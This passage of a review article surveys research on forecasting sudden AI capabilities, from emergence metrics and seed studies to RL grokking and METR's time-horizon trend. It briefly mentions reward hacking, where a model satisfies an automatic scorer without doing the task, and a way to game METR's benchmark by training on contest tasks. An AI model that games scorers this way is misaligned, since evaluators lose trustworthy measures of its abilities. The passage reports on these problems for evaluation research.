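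This seems to be the most serious objection to the 2023 reanalysis, but it does not show that abilities arrive all at once. Scores climbed gradually once the loss fell below 2.2, so the curves bend but do not jump. The 2.2 threshold also does not carry over to other models, because pretraining loss depends on the training text and how the developer tokenizes it. The bend is still a problem for forecasting. Havlík points out that Schaeffer and colleagues' argument depends on predictability, since an ability that a continuous metric makes predictable no longer meets the 2022 definition. By that standard, an ability still counts as emergent if nobody could have predicted from the flat part of the curve where the bend would come.

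### Sampling until the model succeeds

In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) kept the all-or-nothing metric and measured it more precisely. They agreed with Schaeffer and colleagues that small test sets hide low success rates, but they rejected the change of metric because a smooth edit distance does not explain why exact-match accuracy rises suddenly. Their method, PassUntil, has a model attempt the same question until it succeeds once or twice or reaches a limit of about 100,000 attempts. The success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts, so even a rate of one in 100,000 is measurable.

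The researchers trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters. On programming problems and two BIG-bench tasks, the success rate was approximately exp(−*cN*^−α), where *N* is the number of parameters and *c* and α are positive constants that depend on the task. Under this law, multiplying the model's size by a certain factor always replaces the success rate with its square root, the same pattern as when the error rate of each step in a chain halves.

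Hu and colleagues used models with up to 1.5 billion parameters to forecast how well the 2.4-billion model would do on the programming problems. They predicted 5.987%, and the result was 5.990%, a relative error of 0.05%. This was the best of four forecasts by the same method, and the others were off by about 2%, 3% and 19%. The largest error was on naming films from emoji, a task researchers often cite as an example of emergence. The extrapolation was also short, since the largest model was only 1.6 times the size of the next. Even so, the forecasts partly answer Wei's challenge, because a smooth metric helped to forecast an all-or-nothing one. For questions that were too hard for the small models, the researchers used the loss on the right answer to help predict the success rate.

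Hu and colleagues tested eight tasks that required models to pick up an unusual pattern from a few examples, with 20 questions per task. On five of them, success grew faster with model size than the law predicts, which the researchers call accelerated emergence. On the other three, the smallest models never succeeded within the limit, so the researchers left those curves for future work.

Hu and colleagues proved that multi-step reasoning cannot cause this acceleration. If every step follows the law, the success rate of the whole chain grows no faster than the law predicts, because the hardest step eventually limits it. They suggest that a large model may contain several mechanisms for solving a task, and that a faster-improving one takes over as models grow. A curve with two mechanisms fitted the data better, but it has four adjustable constants instead of two, so the better fit is weak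 evidence for this explanation. The researchers acknowledge that they fitted these curves after the fact.

PassUntil does not suit multiple-choice tests, where random guesses often succeed. It would also take a lot of compute on long agentic tasks. At 100 million tokens per attempt, the most that the AI Security Institute allows on its cyber ranges, 100,000 attempts would use 10 trillion tokens.

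### Probability on the wrong answers

Multiple-choice scores can be hard to predict even when the probability a model assigns to the right answer rises steadily. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues investigated the reason in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), using five families of open models and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks.

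A language model assigns a probability to everything it could write next. To score a multiple-choice question, the tester discards everything except the listed options and rescales their probabilities to add up to 100%. The option with the highest probability counts as the model's answer, so the score depends on the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose the right answer to a four-option question has a probability of 40%. The model gets the question right if the three wrong options have 20% each, but gets it wrong if one of them has 50%.

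The researchers measured how closely each question's score followed the amount of computation used in training. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when they used the log probability of the right answer. That share fell to 40% when they rescaled the probability to count only the listed options. Accuracy was even less predictable. Using the Brier score did not help, because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options.

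Those probabilities usually rise along with that of the right answer as training computation increases, but by very different amounts. Among questions where the right answer had the same probability, the probability on the wrong options could differ by several orders of magnitude. Averaging over many questions does not remove the problem. Shifts in probability from one wrong option to another do not cancel out, because a shift matters only if one of those options is close to overtaking the right answer.

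This result qualifies the 2023 paper, in which switching to the Brier score had made LaMDA's jumps disappear. A curve that looks smooth in hindsight can still be hard to forecast from the small models. The researchers suggest predicting the probability of each wrong option on each question, but they do not know whether this is feasible. This source of unpredictability applies only to tests with listed options, so it does not affect agentic tests that score an outcome, such as whether a model succeeds in attacking a network.

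### Larger reanalyses since 2025

The models in these early studies are small and old by the standards of 2026, and later researchers have compared many more tasks and training runs. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores improved predictably as pretraining loss fell on only 18 (39%). The other 28 did not all show sudden jumps. On some, scores got worse as the loss fell, or rose and fell, and on others they were noisy or had no trend. Details of the test also mattered. A set of common-sense questions had an irregular curve in one study and a clean trend in another, which used a different number of answer options and other different settings.

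Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) had more success in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. They ran 130 training experiments at Apple, with models of up to 17 billion parameters. On 12 benchmarks, accuracy followed a law of the same form as Hu and colleagues', with training computation in place of model size. They forecast the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times more computation, with an average error of 2 percentage points and a maximum of 5.6 points, on GSM8K.

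However, Krajewski and colleagues fitted the law only to models that scored at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. Their forecasts therefore show how quickly an ability improves once it is visible, but not when flat scores will start to rise, which was Wei's question. That question matters most for a dangerous capability that no model has yet shown.

Lourie and colleagues found that most tasks had no predictable trend even when the pretraining data and the text used to measure the loss stayed the same, so differences in training data do not explain why the two studies disagree. They may disagree partly because Krajewski and colleagues tested fewer tasks and left scores close to chance out of their fit. Changes in the data make forecasting harder still. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a model's capabilities correspond closely to its pretraining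 loss as long as the pretraining data stay the same. Frontier developers usually change their data between generations, so evaluators comparing released models cannot rely on that correspondence.

The evidence now supports a mixed answer to the original dispute. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, attributes some of the reported jumps to the choice of metric. It also lists sharp changes researchers have seen in continuous metrics, the loss on individual examples and models' internal representations.

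### Changes inside the model

Even when a jump in score remains under a different metric, researchers can infer little from it about what happened inside the model. Krakauer and colleagues reserve the word "emergence" for systems that can be described in a new, simpler way. They argue that a sudden rise in score is not enough evidence of emergence, and that researchers would also need to show that the network had reorganised internally. For example, a computer program may fail every test until the programmer adds the last missing loop and then pass them all, which is an abrupt improvement but not emergence in this sense.

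They also question the comparison with physical changes such as freezing, because temperature is a single quantity, while scale combines an enormous number of parameters and a large body of text, which all shape what the model learns. Their examples of possible emergence concern the structure of what a model learns, not how suddenly its abilities appear. In one example, a model trained only on legal moves in the board game Othello appeared to form an internal representation of the board, with no increase in scale. That evidence is disputed, since a later study described the representation as a large collection of rules of thumb.

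For anyone who has to prepare for a dangerous capability, warning time matters more than the correct use of the word. A model that suddenly becomes able to attack a computer network is equally dangerous whether it has reorganised internally or acquired one missing skill. But the explanation could affect how evaluators look for early signs. Testing for the missing skill might show that a model is acquiring it, while an internal reorganisation might be visible only to researchers who examine the model's internals.

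Rescoring old answers cannot show whether a jump in behaviour reflects a change in a model's internal mechanisms. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures changed abruptly at the same time, and interprets this as a real reorganisation. That is better evidence than a jump in one score, but some of the measures, such as word length and vocabulary, describe the text rather than the network. As of November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* still treats the question of which jumps reflect internal changes as open.

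### Choosing a metric in advance

Schaeffer and colleagues already knew which tasks had jumped when they chose edit distance and the Brier score. An evaluator with only the small models would have had to choose a metric without knowing this, and reasonable choices gave different results. Du and colleagues discuss an earlier study in which the probability of the right option rose smoothly on almost all BIG-bench tasks. They consider that metric misleading too, because the wrong options were also becoming more probable.

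Evaluators could instead track a simpler task whose scores tend to rise before scores on the harder task. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* describes research that uses such proxy tasks, and finds that emergent abilities are harder to predict than others but not entirely unpredictable. But to confirm that a proxy works, researchers need some models that already have the ability it is meant to predict.

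A fairer test of a soft metric would be to choose it, and use it to publish a forecast of the all-or-nothing score, before anyone trains the larger model. For a capability such as self-replication, the forecast would have to cover the complete task, because a model could get better at each part for several generations without producing a working copy of itself.

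## Controlled training runs that watch abilities appear

Published scores usually come from one finished model per size, so whatever the metric, they can't show what happened during training or what a second run would have produced. In a controlled experiment, researchers train many models, changing one factor at a time (such as the random seed, model size or data mix), and test checkpoints saved during training. This lets them distinguish an abrupt change within one run from a difference between two runs. However, only small models are cheap enough to train dozens or hundreds of times.

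### Many seeds at each size

Zhao and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds at each model size. Every run of the smallest models failed on the 40-digit numbers. Runs of larger models either mostly failed or mostly succeeded. The most common result jumped from failure to success at a particular model size, much like the 2022 curves. But the share of runs with more than 20% accuracy rose gradually with model size, as did the average accuracy of those runs.

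If a developer trains three increasingly large models whose chances of success are 20%, 50% and 80%, there is a 64% chance that the results will show a clean switch from failure to success. There is also a 20% chance that a larger model will fail after a smaller one has succeeded, which would make the ability look erratic.

One change in the addition experiment really was abrupt, but it came at a smaller model size than the visible jump. Single-layer models never learned to add the longer numbers, however wide they were. When the researchers fixed the width and added layers, successful runs first appeared at three layers. An evaluator with only one model per size would probably have put the threshold higher, and would have wrongly concluded that models just below it could not learn the task.

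The split between successful and failed runs did not depend on all-or-nothing scoring. The runs still fell into two groups when the researchers replaced exact-match accuracy with the highest loss on any single token of the answer, which changes continuously as the model's probabilities change. On a separate counting task, average accuracy dropped over some range of model sizes because fewer runs succeeded, even though the successful runs kept improving. This is another possible explanation for the curves Wei pointed to, in which scores fall before they rise.

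Zhao and colleagues repeated only the last stage of training for language models. They took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, replaced the weights near the output with random ones, and resumed training on mixtures of news text and MMLU exam questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. With 5% exam questions, most of the smaller models scored near zero. With 10%, they split into a group near zero and a group at or above 25%, the score for guessing. With more than 20%, every run scored around 25% or higher. The larger model reached that level in every run with only 10% exam questions.

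The loss on the exam answers also split into two groups, whereas the pretraining loss did not. However, the groups differed mainly in whether the model answered in the required format, which is a modest skill. Most of each network was also the same in all 80 runs, so the experiment provides little evidence about how a frontier model acquires a difficult ability.

A larger model can also apply an incorrect rule more consistently. Zhao and colleagues trained models to turn English statements into questions, using examples that fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler, incorrect one. They tested the models on sentences where the two rules gave different answers. Models with three layers scored around 70%. Most models with six layers scored 100%, but some scored zero because they consistently applied the incorrect rule.

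### Attention patterns behind sudden learning

Baherwani and colleagues looked for the cause of the sudden, randomly timed jumps in their counting task and found similar jumps on three other tasks: finishing a word that had already appeared in the text, supplying the next number in a list, and working out which of two named people was receiving something.

Attention lets a language model use earlier tokens when it processes the current one. Each layer contains several attention heads, and each head gives every earlier token a weight that determines how much information it takes from that token.

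For each task, the researchers compared the first checkpoint that gave the right answer with the one just before it. They ran the same prompt through both, then copied the attention weights of one head from the later checkpoint into the earlier one, leaving the rest of the network unchanged. They repeated this for every head and kept the 16 that raised the probability of the right answer most. Copying the weights of all 16 together recovered most of the gain. In the counting task, one of these heads attended to the previous token and another to the token that the model had to copy, and the model needed both heads.

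The earlier checkpoint could therefore already do much of the remaining computation, but its attention heads were not yet taking information from the right places. The measured gain is probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the heads using the same prompt on which they measured it. When they repeated the search with other prompts for the counting task in the largest model, two lists of 16 heads shared about 6 on average. That is several times what chance would produce, but most of the heads still differed from prompt to prompt.

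The precedent for this work is *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), by Olsson and colleagues. An induction head completes repeated sequences. If token B followed token A earlier in the text and A appears again, the head makes B more likely. It relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which records what came before each token. Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form in a short period after about 2.5 billion tokens of training, and that models become much better at learning from their prompts during that period.

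Baherwani and colleagues built artificial tasks with known correct attention patterns to find out what makes a pattern hard to learn. In one task, a model had to work out each new cell in a row from three neighbouring cells in the previous row. The rule was equally simple at any row length, but with longer rows the loss took longer to start falling. With 512 cells, no model made progress in 10,000 training steps. When the researchers nudged the attention heads towards the right cells, learning began after about 100 steps regardless of row length. Models with more heads also reached a lower loss, perhaps because each head is another chance to find the pattern. That might explain why larger models learn earlier on average, though the researchers did not test this explanation on the Pythia models.

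As in the quantization model, a model can learn individual items abruptly while its average score rises smoothly. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), the source of the Pythia models with ten seeds, found that average accuracy on multiple-choice benchmarks was much the same for every seed of a given size. Only 2 of the 50 runs were clear outliers. But models that differed only in seed agreed just moderately on individual answers, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Baherwani and colleagues likewise found that a model solved different prompts for the same task at different points in training.

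These jumps are hard to explain by the metric alone. Probability is a continuous measure, but it can hide early progress. A rise from 0.01% to 1% is hundredfold but hardly shows on a graph running to 100%. Measures based on loss avoid this problem because they are logarithmic, and they also show jumps. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) measured how much better Pythia models predicted a random sequence when it was repeated. The advantage rose from 0.02 to 9.7 units of loss while the amount of training text only doubled. Like the loss thresholds that Du and colleagues found, this is evidence against the view that sudden abilities are purely a product of scoring.

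The evidence comes only from small models and elementary skills. Nobody has shown that a skill such as planning an intrusion also depends on a few attention patterns.

How sharp a jump looks also depends on how often the developer saved checkpoints. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) followed three models with about a billion parameters, using ten checkpoints and one seed for each. In one model, a measure of the attention heads rose from 7% to 70% between checkpoints at 117 billion and 264 billion tokens. The data cannot show whether the rise took most of that interval or a small part of it.

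### Forecasting when an ability will appear

Abrupt learning can still be predictable. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) asked when a flat score will start to rise, a question Krajewski and colleagues' law leaves open. Their method relies on fine-tuning, a short period of extra training on examples of a task. A fine-tuned model begins to beat chance at a higher pretraining loss than an ordinary one, so a weaker model can show the ability early. Fine-tuning on more examples makes the ability appear even earlier.

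The researchers modelled accuracy as *B* + *A* · max(*E* − *L*, 0), where *L* is the model's pretraining loss, *B* is the score for guessing, *E* is the loss at which accuracy starts to improve and *A* is the slope of the rise. They fine-tuned checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model on different numbers of examples, *D*, and fitted the curve *E* = *k*(log *D*)^α + *C*. Extending the curve down to the few examples in an ordinary prompt gives a forecast of *E* for models without fine-tuning.

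Snell and colleagues checked the forecasts against models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. The forecasts were within 0.1 units of loss of the actual turning point on all four benchmarks. For MMLU and GSM8K, they worked with models trained using about a quarter of the computation needed for the ability to appear, but a common-sense test and a grammar test required models trained using about half. On MMLU and the common-sense test, the ability still appeared suddenly when the researchers scored the probability of the right answer.

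A fourfold lead is short if a developer increases computation by more than that between models. Snell and colleagues contrast it with a thousandfold extrapolation OpenAI reported for abilities that were already visible. They also doubt that fine-tuning would help as much with agents that must combine many skills. Evaluators would also need suitable training examples of the dangerous capability, and the most informative fine-tuning runs in these experiments often used a few hundred examples.

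Howe uses a signal from inside the network to forecast when an ability will appear within a single training run. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that a capability can appear suddenly while the mechanism behind it develops gradually. If so, behaviour is a poor guide to what is coming. Howe's forecaster tracks the previous-token head that induction heads rely on, and raises an alarm when the strength of this head in the first layer passes a fixed threshold.

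Howe trained 30 two-layer models that differed only in seed, on an artificial language with repeated sequences. The models became able to continue a repeated sequence after 5,650 to 7,400 training steps. The alarm went off a median of 975 steps before that, or about 15% of the training needed to reach the ability, and the order of the alarms almost perfectly matched the order in which the models acquired it. A rule based on the training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning, so in practice it detected the ability as it appeared.

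Howe used half the runs to set a forecast window 300 steps wide, and the ability appeared within that window in all 15 of the other runs. Howe fixed the rules for two further tests before the new runs began. The forecast was right in 10 of 10 runs with a wider network and less repetition in the text, and in 9 of 10 with a different artificial language.

False alarms depended on the language the models were trained on. Howe trained ten models on text without repetition, so that they could not acquire the ability, and the alarm never sounded. Howe then trained ten more models that also could not acquire the ability, using a language in which attending to the previous token was useful for another reason, and the alarm sounded in all ten. These false alarms disappeared when the alarm also required an early improvement in behaviour at the same moment as the internal signal. In models that did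 acquire the ability, this combined alarm gave a median of 1,900 steps of warning. Knowing one component of a mechanism was therefore not enough, because a network could develop that component for another use.

The fixed lead of 975 steps also did not hold under other training settings. Halving the learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the weights, more than doubled the lead, and so did halving the amount of text per step. Across 80 runs, the alarm came fairly consistently at 84% of the way from the start of training to the jump, and a forecast based on that fraction was right in all five runs of a final test. If the same fraction held for an ability that appeared on day 100 of a training run, the alarm would come about 16 days earlier.

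Howe gives four reasons why the method is not ready for frontier models:

- Researchers know the precursor of induction heads, but not of most capabilities that cause concern.
- Frontier developers train each model once, and have no comparison runs in which the capability cannot form, so they cannot measure false alarms.
- A change in the training recipe can invalidate the calibration.
- Nobody knows why the alarm comes at 84% of the time to the jump, or whether the fraction is the same for other capabilities and architectures.

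The first of these seems the most serious, since the other three arise only once researchers have a signal to calibrate. Other internal signals may exist. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) reports that a model in pretraining can represent a distinction before its outputs express it. But the delay is largest early in training, and the outputs later catch up on several tasks, so such a signal gives less warning about a nearly finished model.

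### Reinforcement learning from near-zero reward

The experiments described so far trained models to predict text. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and an automatic check rewards the successful attempts. Training then makes similar attempts more likely. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, call this method a main driver of recent breakthroughs in reasoning models. If every attempt at a task fails, all the rewards are the same and the model learns nothing from that task.

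In reinforcement learning, all-or-nothing scoring can produce a real jump in ability because the score is also the training signal. If the model is rewarded only for complete success, it can learn slowly for a long time and then speed up. When researchers score a finished model, the metric affects only the graph.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with puzzles adapted from a 2010 computer game. The model had to write programs that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented the programming language, so the model could not have seen solutions during pretraining. The 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B solved none of 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each, and ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress. The researchers then gave each program partial credit for the share of test cases it passed. That score rose for about 100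 steps and levelled off, while fewer than 0.01% of programs passed every test case.

Training with partial credit first still helped. When the researchers switched back to rewarding only complete solutions, success stayed below 1% for about 450 steps and then climbed abruptly to nearly 100%. They call this grokking, meaning that a model suddenly finds a general solution after a long period without visible progress. An evaluator who tested the model during those 450 steps would have seen it fail almost every time. The 12,800 failed attempts before training are consistent with an average success rate of up to about 0.02%.

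The warm-up did not work on a harder family of puzzles, where partial credit rose slightly but full success stayed at zero. Training first on a related family helped with the original puzzles, but training first on a different family of similar difficulty did not. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) found that, on a graph-search task, rewards for intermediate progress failed when the model never produced a correct answer. Adding easier examples to the training set eventually led the model to solve the hard ones.

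Huang and colleagues explain mathematically why easier examples help. In their simplified model, the training signal from a task of *L* steps is roughly proportional to *pᴸ*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the AI's chance of getting each step right. The first factor is the completion rate from the chain formula. Compared with *p* = 80%, the signal for a 32-step task is about 22 times stronger at 90% and about 70 times stronger at 97%. A small gain in reliability therefore speeds up the next one, until the signal fades as *p* approaches 100%.

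Shorter tasks provide a usable signal much earlier than longer ones, and they improve the same underlying step. If task lengths in the training set increase gradually, the model starts to succeed at each length soon after the one before. If there is a large gap between lengths, the model has to become almost perfect at the shorter tasks before it succeeds at the longer ones, so the reward for the longer tasks stays near zero for a long time and then rises quickly. According to the theory, the rise is quick in both cases once it begins, and the gap mainly affects how long it takes to begin.

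The researchers tested this by training Qwen models to multiply. A model with 1.5 billion parameters passed 90% accuracy within 100 steps when trained only on three-digit or only on four-digit numbers, but it scored zero for all 1,000 steps when trained only on five-digit numbers. A model with 4 billion parameters learned both five-digit and six-digit multiplication under the same conditions. When the training problems increased in length by small amounts, the models learned one length after another. With larger gaps, such as three, six and nine digits, the models went through long plateaus and never learned the longest problems. However, multiplication problems differ mainly in length, and the researchers acknowledge that hard problems may also require rare skills that models do not learn from easy ones.

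Larger studies of reinforcement learning report smooth average progress. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), success rates follow an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of computation, and the curve's steepness varies between training methods. In the form given by *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), the fraction of the total gain achieved with computation *C* is 1/(1 + (*C*ₘ/*C*)*ᴮ*), where *C*ₘ is the computation needed for half the gain. Going from 10% to 90% of the gain takes 81 times as much computation if *B* = 1 and 9 times as much if *B* = 2.

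The first of these two studies leaves out roughly the first 1,500 hours of processor time because the early results make the fit less stable, so its curve cannot show whether a long plateau came first. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* found that forecasts for mathematics were reliable up to twice the computation used for the fit, but that coding and planning, which are closer to what an autonomous agent does, varied more.

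*Ring-Zero* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on a model with a trillion parameters, far larger than those in the other experiments. The model's accuracy with one attempt per problem climbed steadily throughout training. The share of problems it could solve at least once in 1,024 attempts rose at first and then levelled off. In that run, a test with many attempts per problem would have shown roughly how many problems the model could ever solve, well before it solved them reliably. On Sun and colleagues' puzzles, however, 128 attempts per puzzle gave no sign of what the model would later learn.

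A model's score before reinforcement learning may also be a poor guide to how much it will gain. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 on identical attempts with identical random rewards, and the results differed. Something the model had learned between the checkpoints changed how it responded to the training.

Steady average scores can hide sudden gains on the hardest tasks, so Sun and colleagues recommend tracking those tasks separately. Evaluators tracking a dangerous capability this way would have to test the model at several points during reinforcement learning, because a test at the start could miss an ability that appears a few hundred steps later.

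## Autonomy tests of frontier models and the time-horizon trend

Because frontier models are too expensive to train repeatedly, evidence about them comes mainly from giving the same tests to successive releases. For autonomous work, the longest such record is METR's time-horizon series, which runs from GPT-2 in 2019 to the models of late 2026. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They wanted a single scale because ordinary benchmarks saturate too quickly to compare models as far apart as GPT-2 and o1, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024. They were also thinking of dangerous capabilities that involve complex work without human help, such as self-replication.

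### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts by finding out how long each task takes a person. The original suite had 170 tasks. In 66 of them, a person makes a single decision in under a minute, such as picking the shell script out of four files. Another 97 are software tasks that take between one minute and about 30 hours. One of these takes 56 minutes and involves writing a program to convert data from one format to another by working out the rules from examples. The other seven are machine learning research problems, which METR counts as eight hours each.

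For the longer tasks, METR used timings from professionals with about five years' experience on average. A task's length is usually the geometric mean of the successful times, so successes in 30 minutes and two hours give a length of one hour. Failed attempts are excluded, although only 286 of the 558 attempts at the longer tasks succeeded. For 21 tasks, the researchers had to estimate the length themselves.

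Each model then attempts every task several times. Kwa and colleagues used eight runs per task, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists six as the current number. The scaffold lets the model run programs and commands. Human reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the automatic scorer without doing the task properly.

METR scores every run as a success or a failure. If a task has a continuous score, METR sets a threshold at the level of human performance and gives no credit below it, so most partial progress on the hardest tasks doesn't count. Schaeffer and colleagues blamed this kind of all-or-nothing scoring for many apparent jumps in capability. METR's time-horizon trend is still smooth because it combines results from many tasks of different lengths.

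The next step is to fit a logistic curve for each model, with success declining as the logarithm of task length increases. The chance of success on a task of length *t* is 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)*ᵇ*), where *b* sets how steeply success declines. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve passes through 80%. The fit is fairly good, but measured success drops suddenly at about one minute, where the single-decision tasks end and the longer ones begin.

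Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time.

A two-hour horizon refers to the time a task takes people, not the time a model spends on it. AI agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. METR treats 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people or models could work on them in parallel. A typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals a new problem.

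### The series from 2019 to 2026

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025 (212 days, 95% confidence interval 171 to 249). The 80% horizons were about five times shorter but doubled at nearly the same rate, every 213 days.

In January 2026 METR released a revised suite, Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks, 31 of which take at least eight hours, up from 14 in the old suite. For models released since 2023, the estimated time horizon doubled every 131 days, with an interval of 107 to 161 days. The old suite gave a doubling time of 165 days for the same period, though for a slightly different set of models. The trend became steeper because the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so some of the faster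 pace came from changing the tasks.

Later models soon reached the limits of this suite too. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. In May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that the suite cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

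| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
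| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | measured by May 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The largest increase in time horizon between neighbouring models in 2025 and 2026 is from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, a factor of about 2.3 in less than three months. At a doubling time of 4.3 months, the horizon would have grown by a factor of about 1.5, to 8 hours. That is well inside the uncertainty interval for Opus 4.6, so the increase could be ordinary progress plus measurement error.

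METR published results from a new suite in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), which also reported that capabilities were getting harder to measure. The suite adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of feasible tasks doubles about every 3.6 months. Going from 16 hours to a 40-hour week takes 1.3 doublings, or about five months at that pace. The new figure therefore roughly continues the earlier trend, although it comes from different tasks.

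### A smooth average over tasks that flip

METR's curve also shows how quickly success rises on tasks of a fixed length. Suppose the 50% horizon is five times the 80% horizon. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, and a 50% rate means even odds, so a model's odds on a task of fixed length quadruple each time its horizon grows fivefold. Raising success from 10% to 90% multiplies the odds by 81, from 1/9 to 9. The horizon must grow about 164-fold, or 7.4 doublings, which takes about 32 months at 4.3 months per doubling.

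| Doublings of the horizon | Average success at a fixed task length |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 27% |
| 3 | 40% |
| 4 | 55% |
| 5 | 69% |
| 6 | 80% |
| 7 | 88% |

No single doubling adds more than about 15 points. The number of doublings depends on the ratio between the two horizons. The ratio was 3.9 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which gives 6.3 doublings, and 5.5 for GPT-5, which gives 7.8. The GPT-5 ratio is based on METR figures that tdo (2025) posted in *tdko's Shortform*. With Ord's constant failure rate, the rise would be faster, taking about 4.5 doublings.

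The AI Security Institute's results on its own software tasks are consistent with this pace. In late 2023, the best models it tested succeeded less than 5% of the time on tasks that take a human expert about an hour. In 2025, the best models succeeded more than 40% of the time. On METR's curve, going from 5% to 40% takes 4.3 doublings, or about 18 months. This is a useful check because the institute chose its tasks separately, but its figures are only bounds and the curve for its tasks may have a different slope.

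A model's success rate on a single task can be far from its average on tasks of similar length. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, close to its horizon, which METR then put at 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 succeeded in all six runs on about a third of these tasks, failed in all six on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Chance cannot explain this pattern, because if every task had a 50% success rate, only one in 32 would give the same result six times. Six runs are too few, though, to show that GPT-5 would always succeed or always fail on a given task.

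A small rise in average success can therefore hide large changes in individual tasks. Between o3 and GPT-5, the horizon grew from 121 to 214 minutes on the revised suite. By the same arithmetic, average success at any task length rose by at most 12 percentage points. The horizons would be the same whether the success rate rose by 12 points on every task or about one task in eight went from certain failure to certain success.

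The size of GPT-5's mixed group gives a rough estimate of how long a single task takes to go from "never" solved to "always" solved. Near the horizon, average success rises by about 15 points per doubling. If about a third of tasks are in the mixed group at any time, each task stays there for a little over two doublings, or nine to ten months at 4.3 months per doubling. This estimate assumes that tasks pass from failure to success in order of difficulty as models improve, and some tasks will change much faster than others. An evaluator who tested a new model every three months would see a typical task in the mixed group about three times. With yearly tests, the evaluator would see it there at most once, and about one task in five would go straight from "never" to "always".

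The order in which models start to succeed at tasks is not random. Kwa and colleagues found that models tended to do unexpectedly well or badly on the same tasks, with an average correlation of 0.40 after accounting for task length. Some tasks are evidently harder for AI than their length suggests. Anyone worried about one particular task would need to know how hard it is for models, which the average trend does not show. A model with a half-hour horizon could complete a two-hour task, or the task could remain out of reach until horizons reach a full day.

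The kinds of failure also changed as models improved. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by a GPT-4 model and 32 by o1. The GPT-4 model got stuck repeating a failed action in 12 of its runs, compared with 2 for o1. The sample is small, and o1's failures were on harder tasks, but the difference suggests that better recovery from mistakes explains part of the growth in time horizons.

### Few long tasks and wide intervals

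The most common statistical complaint is that a few tasks determine the results at the top of the scale. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the first suite had only six tasks between two and four hours long, most of them cybersecurity contests. A developer who trained a model on such contests could lengthen its measured time horizon without making it better at software work in general.

METR responded by adding tasks, which reduced the uncertainty for a while. The upper bound for Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the central estimate on the old suite and 2.3 times on the revised one. Then the next models solved most of the long tasks, and the upper bound for Opus 4.6 was more than five times the estimate. Many of the task lengths are also estimates. METR had human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time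 horizons*, report that 29% of tasks in the whole suite have an expert's estimate instead of a measured time.

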